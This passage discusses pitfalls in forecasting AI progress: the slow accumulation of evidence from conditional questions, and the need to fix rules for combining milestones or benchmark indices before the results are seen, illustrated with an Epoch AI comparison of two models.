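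Conditional questions also take a long time to yield evidence. Platforms normally annul a conditional question if its condition isn't met, so if each condition has a 30% chance, only about 30 of every 100 questions can be scored. Suppose the true probability is always 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected lead in Brier score reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 scored questions. Getting that many would take over 1,100 conditional questions, and more if the same burst of AI progress settles many of them at once.

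A forecaster who wants a single verdict from several proxies also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose three independent milestones have chances of 60%, 50% and 40%. The chance of reaching at least one is 88%, at least two 50%, and all three 12%. If the forecaster picks the rule after seeing the results, almost any outcome can count as a success.

The same problem arises when an index combines many tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A forecast that OpenAI would have the best model that autumn was right on the overall index but wrong on software engineering, so the forecaster needed to choose the weights before seeing the scores.
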